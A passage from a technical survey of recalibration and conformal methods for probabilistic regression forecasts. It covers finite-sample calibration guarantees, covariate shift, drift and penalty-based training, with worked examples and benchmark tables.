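Dheur and Ben Taieb proved that recalibration is a case of the same procedure. Their theorem concerns left intervals, which contain everything up to some upper limit. For coverage p and n calibration points, conformal prediction takes the PIT value with rank (n + 1)p, rounded up, and sets the limit to the base model's quantile at that level. With nine calibration points and p = 0.8, this is the eighth-smallest value, 0.98. The limit is the base model's 98% quantile, 24.11 degrees, which is the same as the recalibrated 80% quantile in the earlier table.

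Together, the left intervals at all levels p define a recalibrated forecast distribution. Its map sends u to the number of PIT values up to u, divided by n + 1. Except at the jumps, this map is the lower edge of Vovk's band, where τ = 0. If there are no ties, each left interval has coverage exactly ⌈(n + 1)p⌉/(n + 1). For example, with nine calibration points and p = 0.85, the coverage is 90%.

Dheur and Ben Taieb point out that the empirical, linear and kernel maps do not have this exact guarantee, though the linear map comes close, with an error of at most 1/(n + 1). They suggest that the connection between recalibration and conformal methods explains why both did well on calibration in their experiments.

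Dist-split corresponds to a central interval of the recalibrated forecast. For 80% coverage with nine calibration points, it cuts at 0.01 and 0.995 and gives 15.35 to 25.15 degrees, as before. Izbicki and colleagues state that its coverage is never below the target and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). This guarantee depends on how the quantiles are defined. With ten calibration points, the usual 10% and 90% empirical quantiles are the first and ninth values. Eight of the eleven gaps lie between them, so the coverage is only 73%. Computing ranks with n + 1 fixes this too.

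The two-sided score of Chernozhukov and colleagues is the distance of a PIT value from ½. For the nine PIT values, the scores in increasing order are 0.05, 0.30, 0.31, 0.42, 0.43, 0.47, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.495. For 80% coverage the method takes the eighth, 0.49, and keeps all outcomes with PIT values between 0.01 and 0.99. The resulting interval, from 15.35 to 24.65 degrees, is half a degree shorter than the Dist-split interval, though both cover 80% of outcomes on average.

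Theorem 2 of Marx and colleagues relates conformal intervals of this two-sided kind to recalibrated forecasts. It applies when the score for unusualness is continuous, has a single lowest point and rises on both sides of it. The absolute residual |y − f(x)| is the standard example. Giving this score a minus sign to the left of its lowest point turns it into a calibration score, which increases with y throughout. The absolute residual becomes the plain residual, and the distance from ½ becomes the PIT value minus ½. Theorem 2 states that a conformal interval with coverage c has a probability of

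c ± (1 − c)/(n + 1)

under the forecast H that uses the signed score and an interpolation with λ = 0.

The lower half of this range is wrong, as the temperature example demonstrates. Linear interpolation gives H a value of 0.1 at 15.35 degrees and 0.867 at 24.65 degrees, so the interval has a probability of 0.767 under H. The stated range is 0.78 to 0.82. The slip is in the last line of the proof, which subtracts c from (cn − 1)/(n + 1). The result should be −(1 + c)/(n + 1), but the paper has −(1 − c)/(n + 1). With the correction, the probability lies between

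c − (1 + c)/(n + 1) and c + (1 − c)/(n + 1),

or 0.62 to 0.82 in the example. The substance of the theorem survives, since both ends still approach c as the calibration set grows.

A more important limitation is that the conformal interval may differ from the central interval of the recalibrated forecast. Suppose a point predictor has nine calibration residuals of −1, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, 0, 0.6, 1.5, 3 and 6, so its large errors are all underestimates. The eighth-smallest absolute residual is 3. For a prediction of 20, the conformal 80% interval is therefore 17 to 23, whereas the central 80% interval of the recalibrated forecast is 19 to 26. Under H, 20% of the probability lies above the conformal interval and less than 10% below it.

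Someone who expects the temperature to exceed 23 degrees one day in ten will find that it does so twice as often. The recalibrated distribution avoids this error because it has a separate quantile for each tail. The conformal interval is a degree shorter, which may matter more to someone who cares only about total coverage. In the experiments of Marx and colleagues, conformal intervals were also slightly shorter than central intervals from recalibrated forecasts, and both kinds reached the intended coverage.

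### Comparing the choices on seventeen datasets

Marx and colleagues tested the combinations in 2022 on 17 tabular datasets. They divided each dataset at random into 60% for training, 20% for recalibration and 20% for testing, and repeated this 16 times. The base models were eight small neural networks, as similar as possible apart from their outputs. One predicted a point, one an interval, four predicted 2, 4, 7 or 10 quantiles, one predicted a normal distribution, and the last was an ensemble of normal predictors. Using two scores for the normal distribution gave nine setups, and each was recalibrated with linear, random and flow interpolation, for a total of 17 × 16 × 27 = 7,344 recalibrated predictors.

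Calibration hardly distinguished the base models. The average calibration error on test data was below 0.007 for every type of prediction, after a correction that makes the expected error of a perfect forecast zero. The other measures did differ. The table gives averages over the datasets, and lower is better in every column:

| Base model | Width of 95% interval | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.927 | 0.611 | 0.242 |
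| Interval | 1.832 | −0.051 | 0.256 |
| 2 quantiles | 1.790 | −0.101 | 0.228 |
| 4 quantiles | 1.692 | −0.109 | 0.226 |
| 7 quantiles | 1.629 | −0.103 | 0.226 |
| 10 quantiles | 1.625 | −0.042 | 0.226 |
| Ensemble | 1.795 | 0.384 | 0.227 |
| Normal distribution | 1.851 | 0.433 | 0.233 |

The network that predicted ten quantiles had 95% intervals 12% narrower than the network that predicted a normal distribution, and its CRPS was 3% lower. Its NLL was also lower, which surprised Marx and colleagues because the normal model had been trained on that loss.

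A likely reason is that recalibration gives all normal forecasts the same shape, whereas the spacing of ten quantiles can change with the input. If so, the result is evidence only against normal distributions, not against predicting distributions in general. A network that outputs a mixture of normals can also vary the shape, but the study did not include one. The NLL results call for particular caution because repeated outcome values distort the NLL, and such values are likely in the datasets that count comments on blog and Facebook posts.

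The choice of score and interpolation mattered less. For the network with a normal distribution, the averages were:

| Score and interpolation | Standard deviation | Width of 95% interval | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score, flow | 0.442 | 1.874 | 0.297 | 0.232 |
| z-score, linear | 0.435 | 1.766 | 0.534 | 0.232 |
| z-score, random | 0.438 | 1.776 | Undefined | 0.232 |
| PIT, flow | 0.446 | 1.723 | 0.465 | 0.245 |
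| PIT, linear (as in 2018) | 0.562 | 1.851 | 0.433 | 0.233 |
| PIT, random (Vovk) | 0.587 | 1.851 | Undefined | 0.217 |

No interpolation was best on every measure. The flow had the best NLL and the narrowest intervals, the linear algorithm had the smallest standard deviation, and the random algorithm had the best CRPS, though two of these results are doubtful.

The average CRPS of 0.217 for Vovk's method covers fewer datasets than the other averages, because the detailed results have no CRPS for it on several datasets. These include the wine data, where the other methods have a relatively high CRPS of about 0.43. On the large datasets, such as those on proteins, medical expenditure and superconductors, Vovk's method has the same CRPS as linear interpolation to three decimal places. Its apparent lead therefore seems to come from the missing entries.

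With PIT scores, the flow's narrow intervals came with worse calibration. On the protein data, its intervals were 8% narrower than with linear interpolation, but its calibration error was 0.015 compared with 0.001. On the superconductor data, its error was 0.019 compared with 0.003. Even with 200 units, the flow evidently did not always follow the calibration points as closely as the theorem requires. With z-scores, its calibration errors were as low as those of linear interpolation on both datasets.

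PIT values and z-scores rank outcomes identically when the forecasts are normal, so the remaining differences between the two scores come from how probability is spread between and beyond the calibration points. The tails seem to matter most. On the wine data, the two scores with linear interpolation gave 95% intervals of the same width and the same CRPS, but the average standard deviation was 1.03 with PIT scores and 0.79 with z-scores. A little probability placed far out can change the standard deviation a lot, and the calibration data don't determine where to place probability beyond the largest score.

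If a model outputs a normal distribution, the z-score with linear interpolation is a reasonable default, and the flow is an alternative when the log-likelihood matters. If the user can still choose what the network predicts, the results favour several quantiles. The choice of prediction affected the width of the intervals more than any choice of interpolation did.

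## What the finite-sample guarantees promise

Kuleshov and colleagues guarantee calibration given enough independent data, but don't say how much is enough. Vovk and colleagues guarantee exact calibration for a calibration set of any size. Marx and colleagues guarantee a calibration error of at most (1 + λ)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration points, or 1/(n + 1) for linear interpolation. With 99 calibration points, the bound for linear interpolation is one percentage point.

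These figures are marginal guarantees, which average over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn, so they don't describe the one recalibrated model that the user ends up with. That model's 90% quantile will typically be off by about three percentage points, whichever method produced it. The theorems are still correct, because the errors of individual calibration sets largely cancel in the average.

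### A guarantee for the method, not for one model

Vovk and colleagues make the averaging explicit by treating the calibration data, the test point and the number τ all as random in their definition of calibration. Dheur and Ben Taieb likewise note that the probability in their guarantee is taken over the draw of the calibration set.

The paper by Marx and colleagues is easier to misread, because its Definition 1 treats the predictor as fixed, while Theorem 1 relies on a random calibration set. Definition 1 calls a predictor H ε-calibrated if P(H[X](Y) ≤ p) is within ε of p at every level p, where only X and Y are random. Theorem 1 bounds the error by (1 + λ)/(n + 1) when the probability is also taken over the calibration set. Its proof pools the n calibration pairs with the test pair, ignores their order, and uses the fact that each is equally likely to be the test pair. Once the user has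 a particular calibration set, its scores are fixed and this symmetry no longer applies, so the theorem does not guarantee that every recalibrated model meets the bound.

Pion and Vazquez draw the same distinction for Gaussian processes. They call a forecast calibrated only if its PIT values are uniform given the observed data, and note that conformal predictive systems do not guarantee this for finite n.

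The difference is large in the earlier example with nine calibration points, where the largest PIT value becomes the new 90% quantile. Averaged over calibration sets, a new PIT value falls below the largest of nine with probability 9/10. But for 13% of users (0.8⁹), all nine values lie in the lowest 80% of the PIT distribution, so fewer than 80% of outcomes fall below their "90% quantile". For another 37%, more than 95% of outcomes fall below it.

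### The distribution of the error

The same reasoning gives the exact distribution of the error for any n. Let G be the CDF of the base model's PIT values, and suppose that it is continuous and the calibration points are independent. The true level of the i-th smallest calibration value z₍ᵢ₎ is G(z₍ᵢ₎), the share of future PIT values at or below it. By the probability integral transform, G turns the calibration values into n independent uniform numbers. The true level is therefore the i-th smallest of n uniform numbers. It is at most t exactly when at least i of them are at most t:

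P(G(z₍ᵢ₎) ≤ t) = Σₖ₌ᵢⁿ C(n, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n points. This is the CDF of the Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution. Its mean is i/(n + 1), which is the marginal guarantee. Writing p for this mean, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/(n + 2)).

With 99 calibration points, the recalibrated 90% quantile is at the 90th-smallest PIT value. Its true level averages 0.90 across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 0.030, and is below 0.85 for about 6% of them. With 999 points, the standard deviation is 0.0095. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 points, in which a nominal 90% limit covers less than 85% of outcomes with probability about 0.15, and less than 80% with probability about 0.04.

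Randomisation does not reduce this spread. With 99 points, the empirical CDF, the linear map and Vovk's randomised formula all place the 90% quantile at the same PIT value, so they share the same error. A longer test period does not reduce the spread either, because the model's observed coverage converges to its true coverage, not to 90%.

A user who needs a guarantee for one particular model can choose a more cautious quantile. With 99 calibration points, the 95th-smallest PIT value lies above at least 90% of outcomes for 97% of calibration sets. It lies above 95% of outcomes on average, so the limit is usually higher than 90% coverage requires.

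Pion and Vazquez offer a similar choice for a whole predictive distribution. Their method, BCR-GP, keeps the mean of the Gaussian process but replaces its normal distribution with one from a family whose tails can be heavier or lighter, fitted to cross-validated residuals. One setting uses a high estimate of the variance to produce cautious forecasts, and another is meant to give uniform PIT values. On a standard test function with 150 observations, BCR-GP and a conformal method both improved calibration at 1,500 new points without losing accuracy. The conformal method has the marginal guarantee, whereas the calibration of BCR-GP depends on how well the chosen family fits the residuals.

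### The error over all levels

Someone who uses the whole forecast distribution relies on every quantile level, not only on one. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest gap between G and the empirical CDF Ĝ of n independent PIT values:

P(maxᵤ |Ĝ(u) − G(u)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40/(2n)), or about 1.36/√n. With 95% confidence, the largest error is at most 0.136 for 99 calibration points and 0.043 for 999. Using any other curve inside Vovk's band adds at most 1/(n + 1) to these bounds.

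The typical error over all levels is smaller. Sampling noise in the calibration set causes real miscalibration in the recalibrated model, equal in size to the noise floors for test sets. With n calibration points, the model's true PCE averages about 0.313/√n. If the base model's PCE was already lower than that, recalibration makes it worse on average. Matching a base model with a PCE of 0.05 takes about 40 calibration points, and matching one with a PCE of 0.01 takes about 1,000.

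Vovk and colleagues also prove that recalibrating a perfect base model moves its forecasts away from the truth by an amount of order 1/√n. They compare this to a less conservative form of the medical principle "first, do no harm".

### How many calibration points are enough

Marx and colleagues state that their method can achieve a calibration error of ε with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε. This is true of the average over calibration sets, but a promise about one model needs a number proportional to 1/ε². The last two columns of the table give the approximate number of points needed for 95% confidence:

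| Largest acceptable error | Average over calibration sets | 90% quantile of one model | Every quantile of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 19 | 140 | 740 |
| 2 percentage points | 49 | 860 | 4,600 |
| 1 percentage point | 99 | 3,500 | 18,400 |

Halving the acceptable error roughly doubles the first requirement and quadruples the other two. Small benchmarks have far fewer calibration points than these requirements call for. The smallest of the 57 datasets that Dheur and Ben Taieb used leaves about 30 points for calibration, so the true level of its 90% quantile has a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

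All these calculations assume that calibration scores behave like future scores. When that fails, more data may not help.

### Reusing the training data

Recalibrating on the training data can fail, as the linear quantile models of Bai and colleagues illustrate. About 90% of the training outcomes fall below the learned 90% quantile, so a recalibration map fitted to the same data changes almost nothing. With ten examples per variable, only about 86% of new outcomes fall below that quantile even after recalibration, however large the dataset is.

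Dheur and Ben Taieb use a method that recalibrates the network at every training step. The forecasts are then calibrated on each training batch by construction, but the guarantee does not apply because the network has also learned from that batch. They therefore finish with an ordinary recalibration on separate data. Choosing the best of several base models by their performance on the calibration set is a milder form of data reuse.

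### Tied outcomes

Theorem 1 requires that no two scores tie, but outcomes can repeat. Two days with the same temperature have different PIT values if their forecasts differ, and a neural network with continuous inputs rarely produces the same forecast twice. The marginal guarantee can therefore hold even on the 13 of the 57 benchmark datasets in which ten values account for more than half of the outcomes.

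Ties do cause trouble when the forecasts also repeat. If the earlier rainfall forecast, which gives a 60% probability of no rain, is correct and the same every day, all dry days share one PIT value, and a map without randomisation sends them all to the same number. With plenty of data this number is about 0.6, so the recalibrated PIT value is never 0.3 or less, although calibration requires it to be 0.3 or less 30% of the time. The error at that level is 30 percentage points, regardless of n.

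Even without randomisation, upper limits have at least their stated coverage. In the rainfall example, the 30% quantile is zero rain, and 60% of days are dry, so the coverage is above the stated 30%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the coverage of one fitted model training-conditional coverage, and shows that the beta distribution becomes a lower bound on it when scores can tie.

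### Covariate shift

Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes while the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. Suppose a temperature model always predicts a standard deviation of 2 degrees, but the true value is 2 on calm days and 4 on stormy days. If half of the calibration days are stormy, recalibration puts the 90% quantile 3.8 degrees above the forecast mean. If 90% of later days are stormy, only 84% of temperatures fall below this limit, and a larger calibration set would not change that.

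*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a remedy that weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio w, which measures how much more common its input is in the new conditions. In the example, w is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for stormy days and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for calm ones. For a new input x, calibration point i receives the probability

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) + w(x)),

and the test point receives the remainder, pₙ₊₁. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, used such weights to produce whole predictive distributions, which were calibrated under covariate shift in their simulations. Without ties, the randomised formula becomes

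Q(y, τ) = Σ pᵢ + τ · pₙ₊₁,

where the sum runs over the calibration points with scores below that of y. The rank argument still works, with unequal probabilities. Given the n + 1 pairs but not their order, each pair is the test pair with a probability proportional to its weight. Q is therefore exactly uniform if the weights are correct. In the example, the 90% quantile moves to 4.9 degrees above the mean, and coverage returns to 90%.

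This guarantee is also marginal. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states it for prediction sets, with the probability taken over both the calibration sample and the test pair. Weighting also makes coverage vary more between calibration sets, because a few points count more than the rest. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², the 1,000 calibration days in the example carry about as much information as 610 unweighted ones. If the test input's weight is large enough, the upper limit becomes infinite.

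The main practical difficulty is that the user rarely knows the likelihood ratio. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that earlier weighted predictive systems assumed a known shift, and develops versions that allow for uncertain weights. Weighting calibration points by their similarity to the new input is a different operation, and simple versions of it may lose exact finite-sample validity, according to *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*.

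Weighting also requires the old and new inputs to overlap. In two artificial tests by Vovk and colleagues, the training and calibration inputs were between −1 and 0 and the test inputs between 0 and 1, so no weights could have corrected the shift. No theorem guaranteed that unweighted recalibration would help, but it still lowered the median CRPS in six of eight comparisons.

### Dependence and drift in time series

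Time series can violate the assumptions because neighbouring observations may depend on each other and the relation between forecasts and outcomes may drift. The guarantee in the 2019 draft by Vovk and colleagues requires independent, identically distributed data. Exchangeability is a weaker requirement, but it helps little against drift. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, explains that by a theorem of de Finetti the two assumptions are essentially equivalent for infinite sequences. He calls the assumption of independent, identically distributed data "very limited" and recalls Leibniz's objection to Bernoulli that causes do not remain constant.

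Dependence without drift mainly makes the calibration set less informative. Suppose an indicator records whether each day's outcome falls below its 90% quantile, and its correlation between two days is 0.5 for consecutive days and halves with each further day. The variance of the observed share of outcomes below the quantile is then three times as large as for independent days. With 999 calibration days, the standard deviation of the true level rises from about 0.95 to 1.6 percentage points.

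Ramos and colleagues measure such effects by how far the distribution of a fitted model's coverage moves from the beta distribution. They prove that the error in marginal coverage is at most the average Wasserstein distance between the two. They also cite Oliveira and colleagues (2024), who found only a small loss of coverage for a broad class of dependent processes, including time series.

Drift can make recalibration worse than doing nothing. Suppose outcomes tended to be lower than predicted during calibration, so that the PIT values had density 2(1 − u). The fitted map is then R(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², and the new 90% quantile is the base model's 68% quantile. If the bias later reverses and the density becomes 2u, only 47% of outcomes fall below this quantile, compared with 81% for the base model's own 90% quantile.

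*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents PITMonitor, which tracks a deployed model's PIT values and raises an alarm when its calibration changes. It is anytime-valid, meaning its control of false alarms holds however long it runs. It can detect a loss of calibration that leaves accuracy unchanged, but it reacts much more slowly when drift starts in one part of the data and spreads. PITMonitor does not repair the forecasts, and the paper leaves automatic recalibration to future work.

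Another response is to let the recalibration map change over time. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) shows how much a map can improve the expected log score, which is the negative of the NLL. The gain at time t is

KL(Πₜ ‖ U) − KL(Πₜ ‖ Rₜ),

where Πₜ is the current distribution of PIT values, U is the uniform distribution and Rₜ is the distribution whose CDF is the map. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second. In the example of the reversed bias, the best possible map would gain 0.19, but the outdated one loses 0.81. This result gives the value of a map once the current PIT distribution is known. It does not guarantee that past data will reveal that distribution in time.

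### Online recalibration without a data distribution

*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) drops the assumption of a data distribution. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of bounded outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses to make the forecasts fail.

Their algorithm divides the interval from 0 to 1 into M equal parts and assigns each part its own forecaster of yes-or-no events. Forecaster j predicts the probability that the next PIT value will be at most j/M, so it learns one point of the recalibration map. To recalibrate the base model's probability that the temperature will be 20 degrees or lower, the algorithm finds the part containing that probability and reports the current prediction of that part's forecaster. All the forecasters update after each outcome. They generally need to randomize their predictions, because an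 adversary who could foresee a forecast of 80% would prevent the event.

The guarantee is that the long-run calibration error at any fixed threshold is at most ε and that the average CRPS is at most ε worse than the base model's. Calibration here means that among all days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of 20 degrees or lower, the temperature is that low about 70% of the time. This differs from requiring uniform PIT values, which compare outcomes with quantiles that change from day to day. The calibration error is averaged over time, so errors in one month can cancel errors in another.

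Protection against an adversary requires much more data. With the subroutine that Deshpande and colleagues recommend, the part of the error that shrinks with time is of order 1/(ε√T) after T steps. Ignoring constants, reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε⁴ steps. For an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 steps, or 27 years of daily forecasts, whereas independent data would require on the order of 100 steps.

In experiments, the method had the lowest final calibration error on all four datasets. On Facebook comment data, the error fell from 0.251 to 0.052, but a simpler method based on kernel density estimation reached 0.059. On energy-efficiency data, the error fell from 0.332 to 0.116, which is still large.

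*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) extends such guarantees to many other types of outcome, including classes as well as bounded numbers. It also acknowledges that most real data are not adversarial. When the change in the mix of inputs is known, weighting uses the calibration data far more efficiently than online recalibration, which is more useful when outcomes arrive quickly and the user cannot predict how the data will change.

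## What recalibration does to the quality of forecasts

Recalibration brings a model's quantile levels closer to the observed frequencies on average, but it doesn't always make the forecasts better. A recalibration map fitted on few points adds noise, and setting aside a calibration set leaves less data for training. Scores such as the NLL and the CRPS can show whether the gain in calibration outweighs these drawbacks, because they depend on sharpness as well as calibration.

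### The gain from an exact map

Suppose first that the user knows the exact CDF R of the base model's PIT values. Let r be the slope of R, which is the density of the PIT values. The recalibrated density at the outcome is r(F(y)) · f(y), so the NLL falls by log r(F(y)). The average fall is

E[log r(Z)] = ∫ r(z) log r(z) dz,

where Z is the PIT value of a new outcome. This integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from the uniform distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model is already calibrated. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, prove this result, which means that the PIT values alone determine how much an exact map can lower the NLL.

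The example of Vovk and colleagues, in which the model outputs the square of the true CDF A, shows the size of the gain. A(y)² is the CDF of the higher of two independent draws from the true distribution, so the forecasts are too high. The PIT value is the square of a uniform number and has density 1/(2√z), so the gain is

E[−log 2 − ½ log Z] = 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.307 nats.

The last step holds because ½ log Z, the logarithm of a uniform number, has a mean of −1. A gain of 0.307 nats multiplies the density at the outcome by a geometric average of about 1.36. The exact map, R(p) = √p, turns A² back into A, so recalibration recovers the true distribution at every input.

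Recovery is complete in this example because the model makes the same mistake at every input. Suppose instead that a chain forecasts daily sales in a small shop and a large one, using normal distributions with the correct means. For the small shop the model predicts a standard deviation of 10, but the truth is 20. For the large shop it predicts 100, which is correct. If half of the forecasts are for each shop, exact recalibration has these effects:

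| Shop | Excess NLL before | Excess NLL after | CRPS before | CRPS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.81 | 0.07 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| Large | 0 | 0.11 | 56.4 | 58.7 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.09 | 34.3 | 35.1 |

The excess NLL is the amount by which a forecast's expected NLL exceeds that of the true distribution. Recalibration removes 0.31 of the 0.40 nats of excess. It can't remove the rest because it applies the same map to every forecast, which also widens the large shop's forecasts, and those were already right.

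The average CRPS gets worse, even though the recalibration map is exact. The CRPS is in units of sales, so a small error in the large shop's forecasts affects the average more than a big improvement in the small shop's. The NLL gain does not depend on the scale of the outcomes. Exact recalibration therefore never raises the expected NLL, but it can raise the expected CRPS when some forecasts are much wider than others.

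### The cost of estimating the map

In practice the user has to estimate R, and the estimate is noisy. In Proposition 2 of *Conformal calibration*, Vovk and colleagues assume a base model that already outputs the true distribution, so recalibration can only do harm. They show that recalibration assigns the true p-quantile a new level equal, to within 1/(n + 1), to the share of n uniform random numbers at or below p. The new level differs from p by an amount of order 1/√n.

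Multiplied by √n, the error as a function of p approaches a Brownian bridge, the path of a random walk with very small steps that must end at zero. The error is therefore zero at levels 0 and 1 and typically largest in the middle. Errors at neighbouring levels tend to have the same sign. The errors at the 80% and 90% levels have a correlation of 2/3, so a calibration set that puts the 90% quantile too low will usually put the 80% quantile too low as well.

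The effect on the CRPS is much smaller than 1/√n suggests. If the true CDF is F and the forecast is G, the expected CRPS is

∫ F(y)(1 − F(y)) dy + ∫ (G(y) − F(y))² dy.

If the base model is perfect and the map is the empirical CDF, the squared difference in the second integral averages F(y)(1 − F(y))/n over calibration sets, so the second integral is on average 1/n of the first. Recalibrating a perfect model therefore raises its expected CRPS by 1% with 100 calibration points and by 0.1% with 1,000.

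The NLL is far more sensitive, because it depends on the slope of the map. The empirical CDF has no usable slope at all. Linear interpolation has one, but it is so noisy that it raises the NLL of a perfect model however large the calibration set is. The n PIT values divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and a new PIT value falls into a gap of length D with probability D. The slope there is 1/((n + 1)D), so the NLL rises by log((n + 1)D). The average over all gaps and calibration sets is

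log(n + 1) − (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)).

This is 0.37 nats for nine calibration points and 0.42 for 100, and it approaches 0.423 as n grows. More data does not reduce it, because the slope in each gap always depends on only two PIT values.

That loss is larger than the 0.307 nats that exact recalibration gains for the squared CDF, so with plenty of data, linear interpolation would raise the NLL of even that badly miscalibrated model by about 0.12 nats. Joining only every tenth point with straight lines cuts the loss to about 0.05 nats, and smoother maps also reduce it. The plain linear map works well for quantiles and intervals but is a poor choice for users who care about the log-likelihood.

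### Artificial data and ferry passengers

Vovk and colleagues tested whether recalibration improves four ordinary models: a random forest, two Gaussian processes with different kernels, and a small neural network that predicts a mean and a variance. They recalibrated each model twice, once with the PIT value as the calibration score and once with the plain residual. The residual version is much less flexible because it gives every forecast the same shape and width.

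The artificial outcomes followed a straight line plus noise, in four variants, with 400 training and 100 test observations. With half the training data set aside for calibration, the PIT version and the residual version each had a lower median CRPS than the base model in 12 of 16 comparisons. The PIT version beat the residual version in nine of them. In the three variants where the noise level varied, it also tended to do better on the observations that were hardest to predict.

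The real data were passenger numbers on the Stena Line ferry between Gothenburg and Kiel. The models forecast the final number of passengers from the bookings so far, the days left until departure and the calendar. Vovk and colleagues drew 1,000 training and 100 test observations at random and repeated this ten times. The base models trained on all 1,000 observations. The recalibrated versions in the table used 500 for training and 500 for calibration:

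| Base model | CRPS without recalibration | CRPS with PIT score | CRPS with residual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 16.1 | 17.4 | 13.8 |
| Gaussian process, Matérn kernel | 14.2 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process, radial basis kernel | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Neural network | 41.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

The neural network's CRPS fell by more than half, and its calibration curve also showed the clearest improvement. The Gaussian processes improved slightly, and the random forest got worse with the PIT score.

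Vovk and colleagues also tried four other ways of splitting the data. The samples seem to have differed between splits, since the unrecalibrated forest's CRPS ranged from 14.3 to 20.7 even though it doesn't use the split. Methods can therefore be compared only within the same split. At every split, recalibrating with the PIT score made the forest worse and improved the other three models. The residual score beat the PIT score in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

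The forest's result is probably due to the shape of its forecast, which gives equal probability to each tree's prediction. The forecast CDF is 0 or 1 outside the range of those predictions, and relabelling cannot put probability there, although using residuals can. Noise in the map cannot explain the result, since 500 calibration points should worsen the CRPS by only about 0.2%. The smaller training set cannot explain it either, because the residual version trained on the same 500 observations and did much better than the base model.

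Vovk and colleagues suggest the more general explanation that limited flexibility acts as useful regularisation on datasets of moderate size. They report the same result on many benchmark datasets but say that it still needs to be understood. Flexible methods are optimal in the limit of unlimited training data, so the residual score's advantage should disappear as the training set grows. Until then, it is worth comparing both scores on held-out data, particularly when the base model's predicted shapes are unreliable.

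### Penalising miscalibration during training

A network can also be trained to be calibrated, instead of being corrected afterwards, by adding a penalty for miscalibration to the loss, which is called regularisation. In 2020, Utpala and Rai introduced quantile regularisation, where the loss is the NLL plus λ times a measure of how far the distribution of PIT values is from uniform. The measure compares cumulative probabilities and requires sorted PIT values. Sorting is not differentiable, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation.

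With λ = 20, the penalty lowered the average calibration error on all ten datasets for networks with dropout and on nine of ten for deep ensembles. Some improvements were smaller than their reported uncertainty. On the yacht data, the dropout network's root-mean-square error rose from 3.55 to 5.50, although Utpala and Rai call the losses in accuracy almost negligible.

Dheur and Ben Taieb compared regularisation with recalibration on the 57 datasets of their 2023 study. They trained three kinds of network. Two predicted a mixture of three normal distributions, one trained with the NLL loss and the other with the CRPS, and the third predicted 64 quantiles. They recalibrated the mixtures with the empirical, linear and kernel maps, and the quantile network with conformalised quantile regression, which shifts each predicted quantile by a constant so that it has the right coverage on held-out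 data.

The penalties included quantile regularisation and a smoothed version of the PCE. A third, truncation, acts on each quantile separately. If too few outcomes fall below a predicted quantile, truncation penalises the distance from that quantile to the outcomes above it, which pushes the quantile up. For each dataset, Dheur and Ben Taieb chose the penalty weight λ with the lowest PCE on validation data, among those that raised the CRPS by no more than 10%.

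Recalibration and the conformal method achieved significantly lower PCE than the penalties, whichever network they started from. Recalibration did less well on the other scores. For both mixture networks, it led to a higher CRPS than regularisation. Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute this to the 10% limit, which protected the regularised networks, but not the recalibrated ones, from large losses. For the quantile network, the conformal method was significantly better than the penalties on both PCE and CRPS.

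As expected, the empirical map made the NLL infinite, the linear map raised it substantially, and the kernel map had a smaller effect. But when the network had been trained on the CRPS, the kernel map raised the CRPS significantly more than the other maps did.

For a mixture network trained on the NLL, all the penalties improved calibration significantly without worsening the NLL, the CRPS or the sharpness. Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore recommend recalibration or conformal prediction when calibration is critical, and regularisation when the other scores matter too.

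Combining a penalty with recalibration did not significantly improve calibration, and it tended to worsen the CRPS and the NLL. In Utpala and Rai's tests, by contrast, isotonic recalibration left a smaller error on all ten datasets when the dropout network had been trained with the penalty. The results probably differ because Utpala and Rai appear to have fitted the recalibration map on the training data, where a penalty can make an overfitted network's PIT values less misleading. Recalibration on separate data removes most of the average miscalibration, so a penalty has little left to correct.

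### The price of held-out data

Dheur and Ben Taieb also measured the effect of holding out data for calibration. A separate calibration set left 65% of each dataset for training, while fitting the map on the training data raised this to 80%. The larger training set made the forecasts significantly sharper. It also improved CRPS and NLL slightly, but not significantly. Calibration was significantly worse for the linear and kernel maps. Even so, maps fitted on the training data tended to give better calibration than the penalties.

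In *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024), Dheur and Ben Taieb compared the gain from recalibration with the loss from having less training data. In the main experiment, the network without recalibration also trained on the calibration data, and its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was similar to that of the recalibrated network. When both networks trained on the same 65% of the data, recalibration lowered the NLL significantly across datasets and did not noticeably raise it on any of them. Recalibration therefore lowered the NLL by about as much as the smaller training set raised it, so calibration improved with little net increase in NLL.

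This is a better result for the NLL than in 2023, and the likely reason is an improved kernel map. It folds the probability that the earlier map lost at the ends back into the range from 0 to 1, so its slope is

r(u) = k(u) + k(−u) + k(2 − u),

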